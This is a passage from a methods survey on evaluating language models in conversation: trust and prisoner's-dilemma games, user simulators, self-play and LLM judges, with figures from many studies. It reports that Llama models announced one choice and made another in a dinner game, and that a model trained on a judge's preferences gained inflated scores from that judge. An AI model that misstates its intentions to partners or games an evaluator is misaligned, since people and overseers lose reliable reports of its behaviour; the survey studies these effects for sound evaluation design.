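With four coins and a price of one, D would have to be wrong more than 25% of the time. The true threshold is higher, because a player who checks may die if nobody volunteers in that round.

The game therefore favours models that check little. GPT-5.1 finished with the most coins whatever D did, and Gemini 2.5 Flash with the fewest. In the series where D sometimes failed, 99% of the deaths among Flash's players happened in rounds where nobody volunteered. If checks were free, or a wrong password killed the whole team, checking more would be a better strategy.

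A tester could make this measure finer by varying the price of a check. If a model with four coins checks D whenever a check costs less than two coins but not when it costs more, it is acting as if D were wrong about half the time. The tester could compare that rate with how often D is really wrong. This works only if the model is trying to keep its coins and can weigh the risk, so the tester should first run the test with a machine whose error rate the model knows.

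### Repeated games and their length

Repeated games also let players judge a partner by its past moves. *Interactive Benchmarks* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes a test called the Trust Game, but it is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which both players choose at the same time. Each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other loses 1. After each round, the match continues with a fixed probability δ, so its expected length is 1 / (1 − δ) rounds. Because neither player knows which round is last, neither can plan to defect in it.

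Six models played one another. Qwen3-max scored highest, with 1.87 points per round, and DeepSeek-v3.2 lowest, with 1.65. Only Qwen3-max and GPT-5-mini beat two simple programs, tit-for-tat and a program that cooperates until its partner defects, then defects for the rest of the match.

The ranking changed noticeably when Yue and colleagues varied the expected length from 3.3 to 20 rounds, and most models scored best at about 13. Incentives don't easily explain this. If δ is the probability that a match continues after each round, a player who always cooperates with the program that never forgives expects 2 / (1 − δ) points in total. A player who defects at once gets 3 points in the first round and at most 0 in each later round. Cooperating is therefore better whenever δ is above 1/3, which corresponds to an expected length of 1.5 rounds, and every expected length tested was above that.

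Chance may explain some of the changes. In one published match between Gemini and DeepSeek, both cooperated in all 12 rounds and earned 24 points each. In another, DeepSeek defected in the first round, cooperation never recovered, and each earned 2 points over six rounds. One opening move can decide a whole match, so a ranking should be based on many matches of several lengths.

The score is also a poor measure of trust, because a player earns the most in a round by betraying a partner who cooperates. Yue and colleagues therefore also report how often each model cooperated and how often it defected just after its partner cooperated. The most useful measure of trust would be how often a model cooperates again after being betrayed.

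Other repeated games are closer to lending and buying. *M3-BENCH* (2026) includes a game in which a lender makes loans over eight rounds to a borrower who may default. Another task, about false claims, records how often a model audits its partner and whether trust recovers. The investment game in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) tests reputation rather than trust in one partner, because the same two models never meet twice and learn about each other through gossip.

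### When stated trust and play disagree

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded both how much players said they trusted one another and how they played. In one of their games, five diners split a bill equally, and each orders a cheap or an expensive dish. Everyone earns 3 points if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one, but each diner individually earns more by ordering the expensive dish. Before ordering, the diners announce what they will have. After each of the ten rounds, they rate their trust in one another from 1 to 5.

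The average trust rating in groups of Llama 4 Maverick was only 1.07, even though they nearly always ordered the cheap dish, which suggests trust. They had announced the expensive dish before ordering the cheap one. The scale runs from "will definitely defect/lie" to reliably following through, so a low rating fairly described partners who repeatedly didn't order what they had announced.

By contrast, groups that mixed Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 ordered the expensive dish throughout. At first they promised to order the cheap one, but by the fourth round they were announcing their real choice, and their trust ratings rose even though no model earned more. Shi and colleagues report a rise from about 1.3 to 4.0, but their table of early and late rounds shows smaller increases, such as from 1.3 to 2.2 for a lone Claude rating four GPT-5.2 models.

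A lone Llama among four Claude models also reported more trust over time, from 2.1 to 3.3, while it earned 0.02 points per round and they earned 2.62. In all these groups, the ratings seem to have tracked whether partners kept their word, not whether it was safe to depend on them. A questionnaire should ask about the two separately. The models also saw their own ratings before the next round, which may have influenced how they played.

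The mismatch also appears when a model plays a character. Mannekote and colleagues had models predict, before playing the trust game, how much money their characters would send. The models expected a character's openness to explain about 55 percentage points more of the variation in amounts sent than it did. Over six rounds against a partner who always returned the same amount, the models' predictions of their own play mostly got worse the further ahead they predicted. Reminding the models of their own beliefs brought the two Llama models' play closer to those beliefs but moved Gemma 2's play further from them.

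Studies of other traits find the same gap. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.09 between models' self-descriptions and people's ratings of their behaviour. People's ratings agreed much better with a model judge's (0.51), so unreliable ratings don't fully explain the low figure. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), the correlation between what models said they would do and what they did was 0.04 for direct questions and 0.22 when models compared two situations. A tester who has to rely on self-reports may therefore learn more by asking "which of these two partners would you check first?" than by asking for a rating out of seven.

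Some mismatches between a model's self-reports and its behaviour are sensible. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found many such mismatches, but points out that a general preference can have justified exceptions. An assistant that says it trusts the seller's model might still be right to check the price of an unusually expensive ticket.

A tester can also infer a model's expectations from how it plays a game. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) used trust games to estimate how trustworthy models expect others to be. These estimates were better than data from human players at predicting how much the models themselves gave back, which makes them more informative than a typical self-report. However, the amount a model gives back shows its trustworthiness, and a trustworthy model might still be unwilling to risk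 its own money.

Asking a model about trust can also change the behaviour that its answers are meant to be compared with. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) gave models questionnaires and behavioural tests either in the same session or in separate ones. Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 gave up their answers under pressure 75% to 100% of the time in separate sessions, but almost never in the same session. Giving a trust questionnaire just before a persuasion test could therefore make these models appear nearly impossible to persuade. As with questions about beliefs, it is safer to run the questionnaire and the behavioural test in separate copies of the conversation.

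## Choosing the conversation partner

In a live test, the choice of conversation partner can change the score. The tester can use a fixed script, a bot that follows written rules, a user simulator (a language model that plays the human) or a real person. The rational bot in MindGames and the unreliable teammate in the password game both followed written rules.

Simulated conversations cost much less than conversations with people. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) spent an average of $5.33 on each conversation in which a person got help with a maths problem, and $6.50 on each in which a person got help writing a document. Their simulated conversations cost between 2 and 17 cents each.

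| Partner | Control | Realism | Cost per conversation | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | Complete | Low, since it can't answer an unexpected question | Almost nothing | Exact |
| Rule-following bot | The tester decides what it knows, wants and reveals | Low outside its rules | Low, but the rules take time to write | High |
| User simulator | Partial, since it may ignore its instructions | Unknown until checked | Cents | Replies vary, and the provider may withdraw the model |
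| Real person | Little | High, though role-play differs from a real need | Dollars | Low, since people differ and remember earlier attempts |

A script breaks down when the model does something unexpected, and a simulator may react nothing like a person. But simulators can hold thousands of varied conversations cheaply, so the rest of this section is mostly about when their results are reliable.

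### When the partner does the work

The result of a conversation test depends on the partner as well as the model. Suppose a simulator plays the user with the train to Leeds and opens with "Please cancel my 18:40 train on Friday, as I believe the strike is still on." The model no longer has to infer what she believes or ask which train she means. If it cancels the wrong train and the simulator thanks it, the misunderstanding goes unnoticed. Such a test measures little more than whether the model can follow clear instructions.

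Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared simulators with people on 165 customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. In each task, a customer asks an agent to do something such as change a flight or return an order. They recruited 451 people to play the customers, with three conversations per task, and had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

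In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. The agent asked for a name, a postcode and, if available, the order number. A person playing the customer typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, in the same role, gave these details in full sentences and explained that it didn't remember the order number. It finished in three turns, while the person took eight. In another task, a person told the agent bluntly that it had the wrong reservation. GPT-4o apologised for its own uncertainty and told the agent to add three bags to the wrong trip.

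### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues summarise such differences with a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100, which is the average of six scores. The table shows the scores of the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1. The figures for people come from comparing one group of participants with another, so they show roughly how high a very good simulator could score.

| Part of the index | What it compares | DeepSeek-V3.1 | People |
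|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Message length, politeness and similar habits | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| Information | How much the customer reveals, and how early | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Clarification | Uncertainty, questions and pushback | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Reaction to errors | Frustration, accusations and changes of plan | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Outcomes | How often the agent succeeds on easier and harder tasks | 88.1 | 91.9 |
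| Ratings | Answers to a survey about the agent | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| **Index** | Average of the six | **76.0** | **92.7** |

The first four parts use the Dice coefficient, which compares how often a simulator and people do something. If the simulator's rate is *M* and the human rate is *H*,

Dice = 100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*) ÷ (*M* + *H*).

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, so its score for politeness is

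100 × 2 × 15.3 ÷ (49.0 + 15.3) = 47.6.

GPT-4o did worse at matching how often people write short messages. People's messages were three words or fewer 29.0% of the time and GPT-4o's 1.0%, so it scored only 6.7.

Dice scores can exaggerate differences in rare behaviours. In a smaller comparison, people asked for clarification in 0.8% of their messages. A simulator that never asks scores 0, while one that asks in 1.0% of its messages scores 89. A tester should therefore look at the rates as well as the scores. The category for reactions to errors can also be misleading, because it counts words of frustration anywhere in the conversation, whether or not the agent has just made a mistake.

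### Success rates and ratings

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, with a highest rate of 77.8%. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode", in which the agent never has to cope with vagueness or impatience.

Participants' own mistakes may explain part of the gap. The agent succeeds only if the final database exactly matches the expected one, so a participant who forgets part of the instructions can make it fail. Participants thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the automatic check marked as failures. This fits the explanation, though participants may also have missed some of the agent's mistakes.

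Newer models don't seem to have removed the problem. In *MIMESIS* (2026), Phan, Huynh and colleagues report that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded 82% to 84% of the time with simulators built on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared with 63.6% with people. But the human figure matches the one Zhou and colleagues obtained with GPT-5.2. If it comes from their study, some of the difference could be due to GPT-5.5 being a stronger agent than GPT-5.2.

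Simulated users were also too generous when they rated the agent. GPT-5.1 answered the same survey about the same conversations as the human participants. It overestimated how humanlike the agent seemed by 55% of the scale, and the agent's overall performance by 18%. A simulator's ratings are therefore a poor substitute for asking people whether they felt understood, and they can't show whether people would trust the agent with their money.

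### Making a simulator less agreeable

In a test by Zhou and colleagues, telling the simulator to behave more like a person did not solve the problem. They instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration after errors. The share of its messages that were polite fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But it expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did and showed slightly less emotion than before, and its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

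*AutoSim* (2026) reports a similar problem with simulated search users, who wrote 37.5 words per message compared with 12.8 for real users. A classifier could still easily tell simulated sessions from real ones even when the prompt included real examples. Changing the model's weights worked better than changing the prompt.

Phan and colleagues trained a small model on real conversations and on people's reports of what they were thinking as they wrote. On a version of the index without the survey, the model scored 80.2, compared with 76.7 for GPT-5.5 and 91.8 for people. More importantly for testing, the agent's success rates with the model were much closer to its success rates with people.

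Training a simulator on human messages does not guarantee that it will behave like a person, though. UserLM-8B, an earlier simulator trained this way, scored only 62.0 on the full index and sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. Agents succeeded less often with it than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to its difficulty in following the task. A lower success rate is therefore not enough to show that a simulator is realistic.

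### Why a poor imitation can still rank assistants correctly

Dou and colleagues were much more optimistic about simulators. They collected 909 conversations between 107 people and nine assistants, half about maths problems and half about writing documents. They then had GPT-4o play the users and rate the assistants, and checked whether its ratings ranked the assistants in the same order as people's ratings.

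They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. To reduce noise, they averaged the ratings within 27 groups, such as one assistant's conversations about the hardest maths problems. Giving the simulator a profile of the user raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.77 for maths and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents. For maths, the most useful profile described how the person interacted, such as how long their messages were and whether they asked for clarification. For documents, including what the person knew and wanted also helped.

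These results are compatible with those of Zhou and colleagues because a simulator can rank assistants correctly even if it gets all their scores wrong. Suppose one assistant succeeds with 70% of people and another with 55%. A simulator that adds 15 points to both will score them at 85% and 70%, which is too high but keeps them in the right order. The ranking can be wrong if the simulator raises one assistant's score more than the other's. For example, if the first assistant does better because it asks good questions, a simulator that volunteers all the answers could erase its lead. Tests of grounding are especially vulnerable to this problem because they are meant to measure how assistants ask questions and check understanding.

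The simulators in these studies also had different information. Dou and colleagues' best simulators had profiles of particular people, while most of Zhou and colleagues' simulators had only the task instructions.

The profiles may also have inflated the correlations. GPT-4o wrote each profile from the same conversation the simulator would re-enact. If a weak tutor had left a student confused, the profile might describe a confused student, and the simulated lesson with that tutor would tend to go badly too. Dou and colleagues avoided this problem in a later comparison of 18 assistants by giving them all the same set of profiles. For conversations about documents, 17 of them scored between 8.8 and 9.1 out of 10. The simulator could be used to identify a very weak assistant, but the differences among the rest were too small to rank them reliably.

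*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), by Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, a different team, gives more direct evidence that a more realistic simulator can be no better at ranking agents. They ran six simulators on 351 real sessions in which people had worked with agents on apps, designs and other projects. Of the 36 possible pairs of the nine agents, the simulator from SimulatorArena put 30 in the same order as real users' reactions did, while one built on Claude Sonnet 5 managed 26. (These counts follow from the published correlations of 0.67 and 0.44, assuming no ties.) Yet the Sonnet simulator behaved more like real users overall, scoring 87 to the other's 79. Four pairs is a small difference, but the more realistic simulator was clearly not better at ranking the agents.

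### Faults that a realism score can miss

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also tested whether measures of simulator quality detect faults. They introduced ten faults into a simulator, for example by telling it to approve broken work, favour one agent or pursue a different goal. Their own set of measures detected all ten, SimulatorArena's measures detected six, and the Sim2Real team's index detected none. The comparison favoured their own set, since they also chose the faults, and a set counted as detecting a fault if any one of its measures did.

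Their measures also missed some faults. The undamaged simulator wrote more messages than real users do. Making it stop too early brought its average number of messages closer to the human average, so it looked more realistic even though it had stopped checking the agent's work. Testers need to read some of the conversations because two faults can cancel out in an average.

In one example from the study, a user had asked for a name, logo, description and banner for a video channel. One agent delivered the images, and another delivered only text prompts for making them elsewhere. The simulated user called both packages "perfect". Comparing its reactions to good and bad work would reveal this lack of discrimination, which counting polite words would miss.

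### What changes when the simulator changes

An agent's score can depend on which model simulates the user. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's 115 shopping tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If two laboratories tested different agents with different simulators, they could easily mistake a 9-point difference like this for progress.

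They then had people do 18 of the tasks. On tasks where the agent had failed all five simulated attempts, it succeeded in 30.8% of attempts with US participants. On tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five, it succeeded in 39.0%. The simulator therefore seemed to make hard tasks too hard and medium ones too easy. Some of the gap on the hard tasks is probably luck, because an agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task has a 33% chance of failing it five times in a row.

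The simulator also represented some groups of people better than others. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average gap between simulated and human success rates was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. An evaluation that relied on the simulator would have missed much of the second group's difficulty.

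The choice matters even more when developers use simulated conversations to train an assistant. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant in the same way, changing only the simulator. One copy practised with a model instructed to act like a user, and another with a version of that model trained on real users' messages. Then 283 people worked on a piece of writing over at least five turns, choosing at each turn between replies from two assistants.

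People preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing model to the original 50.6% of the time, about what chance would produce. They preferred the assistant trained with the more realistic simulator to the original 58.1% of the time, and to the other trained assistant 57.3% of the time.

A test that used only the role-playing simulator would not have shown this. The table shows the average ratings, out of 100, that model judges gave the three assistants with each simulator.

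| Simulator used in the test | Original assistant | Trained with role-playing model | Trained with realistic simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing model | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Realistic simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |

With the role-playing model, both trained assistants seem equally good and 20 points better than the original. The realistic simulator separates them by nearly 10 points and ranks them in the order people preferred. But it still gives the first trained assistant a 12-point lead over the original that people didn't notice, so it couldn't replace the human study. The assistants were small and the human tasks all involved writing, so the effect may differ for larger assistants or other tasks.

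### Models paired with themselves

Researchers often save effort by having a model talk to a copy of itself, which is called self-play. The copies share habits, associations and phrasing, so they may understand each other without the work a stranger would require. In the tangram game, for example, GPT-5 did much better with a copy of itself than with students.

The remedy is to cross the models, pairing each with the others as well as with itself. For models A and B, let *S*ᴀʙ be the score when A takes the first role and B the second. The advantage of playing with a copy is then

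(*S*ᴀᴀ + *S*ʙʙ) ÷ 2 − (*S*ᴀʙ + *S*ʙᴀ) ÷ 2.

If model A scores 90 with itself, model B scores 70 with itself, and the mixed pairs score 72 and 68, same-model pairs average 10 points more than mixed pairs (80 versus 70). Shared habits might explain this advantage, but it could also arise if a pair does only as well as its weaker member, because mixed pairs would then score about 70 even if habits made no difference. The calculation is therefore most informative for models of similar ability.

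Pairing different models doesn't always lower scores. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. Teams of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points, teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3, and mixed teams scored in between. Older game-playing programs, which had learned by playing with copies of themselves, did much worse with unfamiliar partners. Language models may cope better, at least in games with fixed rules, because they communicate in ways that other models have also learned.

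Who goes first can also matter. In a maze task from *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), o3 paired with the weaker GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.77 when o3 started and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did. When o3 went second, it partly copied its partner's less careful way of describing the maze. A tester should therefore run each pair in both orders. Counting messages is also useful, because in the bomb-defusal game used in *GPTNT* (2026), models on average communicated more with a different model than with a copy of themselves.

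Using a simulated user can accidentally turn an evaluation into self-play. If GPT-5.5 plays both the user and the assistant, the assistant may find the user unusually easy to understand. Seshadri and colleagues suggest that using the same model for both roles also gives more consistent results, since scores varied least when GPT-4o played both. Three runs per simulator are too few to confirm this, and consistent scores may only mean that the two sides share the same blind spots.

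### Checking a simulator before relying on it

The tester should begin with a pilot in which people from the intended audience talk to at least two assistants that differ in the skill of interest. The pilot should include easy and hard tasks. Several people should do each task, because one person's experience is a weak standard for judging a simulator. When two of Dou and colleagues' participants wrote about the same topic with the same assistant, they gave their conversations different ratings 78.5% of the time.

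The simulator then does the same tasks with the same assistants. The tester compares the simulated conversations with the human ones on message length, when the user reveals each important fact, how often the user corrects a misunderstanding, and how often the assistants succeed at each level of difficulty. One assistant should make deliberate mistakes, such as booking the wrong train, so that the tester can see whether the simulator objects as often as people do. If the tester adjusts the simulator after seeing these results, the new version should be checked against new human conversations, because it may match only the people in the pilot.

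If the simulator passes, it can run the full test. The tester then repeats the ranking with a second simulator, which should come from a different model family and preferably be trained on real users' messages, since two assistants role-playing as users may be agreeable in the same way. Where the simulators disagree about which of two assistants is better, people should talk to both assistants. People should also compare a sample of the pairs on which the simulators agree, because both simulators may be making the same mistake.

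## Scoring turns and whole conversations

Once the conversations are over, the tester has to score each transcript. There are at least four ways to do this for the user with the train to Leeds.

| Method | What the tester records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Task outcome | Whether she ends up with the right ticket | A lucky guess, or how hard she had to work |
| Coded behaviour | Whether the assistant asks which train she means | Whether the question was worth asking |
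| Ratings by people | Whether she felt understood | Mistakes she didn't notice |
| Ratings by a model judge | How well the transcript meets a rubric (a written scoring guide) | Whatever the judge tends to overlook |

*ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) found that two of these methods can rank models very differently. Nine models each had 2,620 conversations with a simulated user, who made a vague request and then two follow-up requests. A model judge decided whether each request had been met and separately rated the conversation's quality on five aspects. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.23. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest quality score but met 56.3% of requests, the second-lowest figure. Claude Opus 4.8 came second on quality and met the most requests, 69.6%.

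The quality ranking also depends on the weight given to each criterion. Correctness counted for 30% of the score; consistency, relevance and efficiency for 20% each; and adaptability, which includes handling clarifications, for 10%. With these weights, GPT-5.4-mini beat Opus by 0.817 to 0.809. Swapping the weights of efficiency and adaptability would put Opus ahead by 0.839 to 0.827. Testers should therefore choose the weights before they see any results.

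### Combining turns into one score

Gong and colleagues give a general formula for scoring a conversation. Each turn receives a score from 0 to 1 on several aspects, such as empathy and clarity. A rule combines these into one score for the turn, and the conversation's score is a weighted average over turns:

conversation score = Σ *w*ₜ × *A*(*a*₁ₜ, …, *a*ₘₜ), summed over *t* = 1, …, *T*.

Here *a*₁ₜ to *a*ₘₜ are the scores for the *m* aspects at turn *t*, *A* is the rule that combines them, and the weights *w*ₜ add up to 1. A model's overall score is its average conversation score over many conversations.

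If *A* is an ordinary average, a high score can hide a low one. To prevent this, YS and colleagues combined their four scores with a geometric mean, the fourth root of their product. GPT-5's best scores for sharing (0.78), asking (0.29), speed (0.99) and avoiding serious leaks (about 0.95) have an ordinary average of 0.75 but a geometric mean of 0.68. Its overall score is lower, at 0.62, because they combined the scores within each scenario first, and a single zero makes that scenario's score zero.

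The weights matter just as much. Suppose the assistant misreads the user's first request in conversation A but then recovers, while in conversation B it starts well but loses track of which train she means.

| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Conversation B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The two conversations have the same mean, but other summaries rank them differently.

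| Summary | A | B | Better conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.60 | Tie |
| Last turn | 0.8 | 0.4 | A |
| Slope (average change per turn) | +0.14 | −0.12 | A |
| Worst turn | 0.2 | 0.4 | B |

The mean gives every turn a weight of 1/5, and the last-turn score gives turn 5 all the weight. Weights that rise from 1/15 to 5/15 are a compromise, and they give A 0.69 and B 0.52. The slope of a straight line fitted to the five scores doesn't measure how good the conversation was overall, so a conversation that improves from 0.1 to 0.3 scores higher than one that stays at 0.9.

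The slope suits a test of whether partners build common ground, as long as the tester also reports the mean. The lowest turn score matters more when a mistake can't be undone, such as buying the wrong non-refundable ticket. *Soda-Eval* (2024) argues that the lowest turn score represents a conversation better than the mean, because a conversation with a critical error can't be good. But most of its conversations then received the same score, which makes them hard to compare. The lowest score also tends to be lower in longer conversations, because they have more turns that could go wrong.

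All-or-nothing scoring is stricter still. Opus met all three requests in only 39.8% of ToolTurns conversations, but scoring this way ranked the models almost the same as scoring by the share of requests met (a correlation of 0.97).

An average of turn scores cannot replace asking the user about the whole conversation. *User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation* (2021) found that the mean turn score matched outsiders' ratings of whole conversations reasonably well, but not participants' ratings. Participants may have forgotten parts of the conversation, which outsiders could reread. Later turns also influenced the overall ratings more than earlier ones did.

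### What the judge should see

A judge can score a turn after reading either the conversation so far or the whole transcript. Later messages help reveal misunderstandings. *Beyond Turing* (2019) reports that raters who couldn't see the user's next message tended to overrate the assistant's reply. In *Domain-Independent turn-level Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (2019), raters saw the full conversation and used signs such as the user rephrasing a request to help pinpoint the faulty turn.

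But a judge who sees later turns can reward a lucky guess. Suppose the assistant buys a ticket for the 18:40 without asking which train the user means, and she replies "perfect". A judge who sees her reply may rate the turn highly, while a judge who sees the conversation only up to the purchase should mark it down as a guess. Hiding later turns is better for judging whether the model acted sensibly on what it knew, and showing them is better for judging whether the partners understood each other.

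In either case, the judge needs the earlier turns. According to *Context Does Matter* (2024), raters who saw no earlier context gave more positive ratings, possibly because they had too little evidence to mark a reply down. Missing context can also make a judge too harsh. The ToolTurns judge saw only the part of the conversation about the current request, so it could penalise a model for using a fact it had found earlier. All nine models did worse on follow-ups than on the first request, and Gholami and colleagues don't know how much of this drop comes from the judge's limited view.

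The judge may also need the partner's hidden goals and beliefs. YS and colleagues gave their judge every player's private facts and sharing rules, without which it couldn't tell a leak from a harmless remark. But a judge that has been told the user is mistaken about the strike may penalize the assistant for missing the mistake even if nothing the user said hinted at it. To avoid this, the tester can ask one copy of the judge, without the hidden information, whether the assistant acted reasonably, and another copy, with the information, whether it succeeded.

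### Agreement beyond chance

To find out whether a judge is any good, testers usually compare its scores with people's. The share of cases in which they agree can be misleading, because two raters who nearly always give the same answer will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose a person and a model acting as a judge both label 100 conversations as "understood" or "misunderstood". The table compares a sample in which misunderstandings are rare with one in which they make up half the cases.

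| | Misunderstandings rare | Misunderstandings common |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "understood" | 82 | 42 |
| Both say "misunderstood" | 2 | 42 |
| Only the person says "misunderstood" | 8 | 8 |
| Only the judge says "misunderstood" | 8 | 8 |
| Observed agreement | 84% | 84% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 82% | 50% |
| κ | 0.11 | 0.68 |

In the first sample, each rater said "understood" for 90 of the 100 conversations, so they would agree by chance in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases. The judge found only two of the ten conversations that the person thought had gone wrong, even though the two raters agreed on 84% of all conversations.

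In *ES-MemEval* (2026), a test of emotional support, a judge also matched people's scores on 86.7% of one system's conversations and 70% of another's, but κ was 0.19 for the first and 0.57 for the second. People had rated nearly all the conversations highly, which left few differences for the judge to detect. A low κ can therefore mean that the sample contained too few failures, in which case the tester can add more before rejecting the judge. For ratings on a scale, a weighted κ treats a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

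### SOTOPIA's seven scores

*SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to have a model judge social skill over whole conversations. Two characters with private goals, such as a buyer and a seller haggling over a chair, talked for up to 20 turns. GPT-4 and crowdworkers scored each character on seven dimensions in 200 of these conversations. The table shows how closely GPT-4's scores correlated with the crowdworkers'.

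| Dimension | Range | Character played by a model | Character played by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieving its goal | 0 to 10 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Relationship with the other character | −5 to 5 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Following social rules | −10 to 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Gaining knowledge | 0 to 10 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
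| Keeping secrets | −10 to 0 | 0.22 | Not given |

GPT-4 was most useful for judging whether a character had achieved its goal, which is often clear from the transcript. The low figure for secrets may partly reflect a lack of variation in the scores, since all four models averaged between −0.14 and −0.07 on a scale that goes down to −10.

As with simulators, a judge's scores can correlate highly with human scores and still be too high or too low. When GPT-4 disagreed with people, it usually gave the higher score, and it often overrated characters on secrets and social rules. Both dimensions matter for trust, so a tester should compare average scores as well as correlations.

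The overall score was a plain average of the seven dimensions, despite their different ranges. The highest possible score is therefore 5.7, so GPT-4's average of 3.3 is better than it would be on a 10-point scale.

A judge becomes less reliable once developers train models to score well with it. In *SOTOPIA-π*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a small Mistral model on conversations that GPT-4 had rated highly, some of them GPT-4's own. On the hardest tasks, GPT-4 scored the trained model at 5.71 for achieving its goal and itself at 5.89, a gap of 0.18 points. People scored them at 4.29 and 5.25, a gap of 0.96.

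### How well newer judges agree with people

Newer LLM judges can agree closely with people, but how closely depends on the question. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared how experts, crowdworkers and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated 200 conversations in which one person supports another. Over 21 rating questions, the median weighted κ was 0.58 between experts, 0.60 between the experts and Gemini, and 0.33 between the experts and the crowdworkers. The comparison slightly favors Gemini, because its ratings were compared with the median of three experts' ratings, which is less noisy than any single expert's rating.

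Gemini's ratings agreed well with the experts' on whether the supporter encouraged the other person to say more (0.86), which is easy to see in the text. Agreement was much lower on whether the supporter dismissed the person's emotions (0.17), though pairs of experts agreed with each other at between 0.35 and 0.51. A judge with this weakness could miss the replies that leave someone feeling misunderstood.

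The ToolTurns judge also did better on the more concrete question, with a κ of 0.68 for whether a request was met and 0.53 for quality. A judge can hardly match human ratings well when the raters themselves disagree. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025), human raters reached a κ of only 0.34 on how satisfied the parties were, and three model judges scored between 0.23 and 0.36 against the human majority.

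Some reported agreement rates are weaker evidence of a judge's reliability than they seem. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), the judge agreed with a person in 92.5% of 80 cases, but one of the researchers did all the human scoring, and the figure isn't corrected for chance. In *MindTailor* (2026), pairs of model judges agreed 66% to 76% of the time on which of two replies was better or whether they tied. That is higher than the 63% for people in an earlier study, but models can agree because they share the same blind spots.

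### Own-family, order and length biases

In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 21 judges pairs of conversations, with a single flaw planted in one conversation of each pair. A judge had to pick the better conversation, find the flawed turn and name the type of flaw. When GPT-5.5 wrote the conversations, it ranked second as a judge and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked eleventh. When Opus wrote them, Opus rose to third and GPT-5.5 fell to seventh, while the other judges kept almost the same order.

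Tang and colleagues call this a self-preferential bias. But the same model wrote both conversations in each pair, so the judge wasn't choosing its own writing over someone else's. It may be easier for a model to spot flaws it introduced. Either way, the model that writes the test material shouldn't also be the judge.

*DialogueForge* (2025) found no sign that GPT-4o favoured its own conversations, since it also did well when Claude 3.7 was the judge. However, Google's Gemma 2 did surprisingly well when Google's Gemini was the judge. The two judges applied different tests, so this is only weak evidence that a judge favours models from its own developer. The simplest safeguard is to use judges from two or three developers and check whether the ranking changes.

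Judges may also prefer whichever conversation comes first, or the longer one. Tang and colleagues randomised the order and required flawed turns to be about as long as the others. With real conversations, the tester can show the judge each pair in both orders and count a win only if the verdict stays the same. To test for length bias, the tester can pad some replies with harmless repetition and see whether their scores rise. The length test is especially important when comparing models with people, who usually write much less.

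Weaker judges also had trouble naming the flaw. The label "no clarification" means that the assistant guessed what an ambiguous question meant instead of asking. The weakest judges chose this label about 15 percentage points less often than the flaw occurred, and labelled far too many flaws as evasion instead. A tester studying grounding should therefore check that the judge can recognise when an assistant fails to ask for clarification.

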